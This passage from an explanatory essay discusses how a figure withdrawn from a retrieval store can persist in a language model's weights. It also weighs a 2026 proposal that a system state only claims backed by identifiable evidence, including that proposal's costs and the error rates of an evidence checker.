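When the scandal breaks, the developer deletes every row that names the magazine in either column, and the next user gets the survey's figure. If the store had no survey, the search would find nothing. With only the first two columns, the developer would delete the magazine's row and keep the blog's. The last column serves the same purpose as a recorded reason in Doyle's truth maintenance system, but somebody has to fill it in, and bloggers often don't say where they found a number.

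Deleting a passage from the search index doesn't change the model's weights. If the model learned 31 kilograms in training, it may still give that figure when the search finds nothing, and perhaps even when the prompt contains the survey. "Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models" notes that retrieval doesn't guarantee that a model uses the passages it receives.

Combining the two kinds of knowledge can make this worse. Huang and colleagues found that citing from memory worked better than citing search results when the search was poor, and worse when it was good. A system that used both generally did best, partly because it could fall back on the model's memory when the search results were inadequate. After a scandal, that fallback would bring back the figure the developer had just deleted, because an empty search result looks the same whether the developer removed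 the passage or the store never had it. A simple precaution would be to replace a withdrawn passage with a notice of its withdrawal.

Developers could also try to keep facts from entering the weights. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which removing or anonymising names in the training text suppressed the learning of facts. A model trained this way would depend more on its store, so deleting a source from it would remove more of what that source taught. But the model would presumably be worse at tasks that need background knowledge, including judging whether a search result makes sense.

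### Stating only what can be traced

*Position: The Data Provenance–Parametric Divide in Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that a model's weights can't reliably show where a fact came from, and that this gets worse as models train on text written by other models. It proposes that in factual settings, a system must identify evidence that entails a claim before stating it, and otherwise decline to answer. One part of the system would write the text and a separate part would decide which claims to let through. The paper also proposes the Parametric Leakage Ratio, which measures how much a system states without such evidence.

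Under this rule, a claim that lost its evidence would disappear from the system's answers even if it stayed in the weights. That solves the problem of the empty search result, because the developer wouldn't need to find the claim inside the model or unlearn it, and could judge the system by what it states.

A claim with identifiable evidence can still be false. The magazine's article states that households throw away 31 kilograms, so before the scandal the system would have given that figure and cited the article. The preprints on bixonimania would also have met the rule's requirement. The rule makes a bad claim easier to withdraw later, but the system needs a separate way to judge its sources.

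The rule could also exclude many true facts. A model that knows the capital of Australia from thousands of documents would have to look it up or keep quiet. Common facts are usually easy to look up, so for them the rule would mostly add time and computing. Huang and colleagues estimate that one search-based method needed about 130 times as many input tokens per question as their own model. The main loss would be obscure facts that the model has right but the store doesn't contain. People often state such facts without remembering where they learned them, and most theories of justification allow this, at least when the original source was good. The paper's own example of where the rule matters is healthcare, and a model has more reason to withhold a confident but untraceable answer about a drug dose than one about a film's release date.

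The part of the system that checks evidence will make mistakes too. Chang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether web passages stated particular facts, then checked 100 of its positive and 100 of its negative judgements by hand. They found a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. Many of the errors were borderline cases in which a passage implied a fact without quite stating it. Newer models may do better, but a similar checker would still accept some unsupported claims and reject some supported ones. It would also need a rule for claims like the town's 310 tonnes, which a single passage may not state but which can be calculated from two passages together. If it accepts the calculation, it has to record both passages as evidence, as Doyle's system would.
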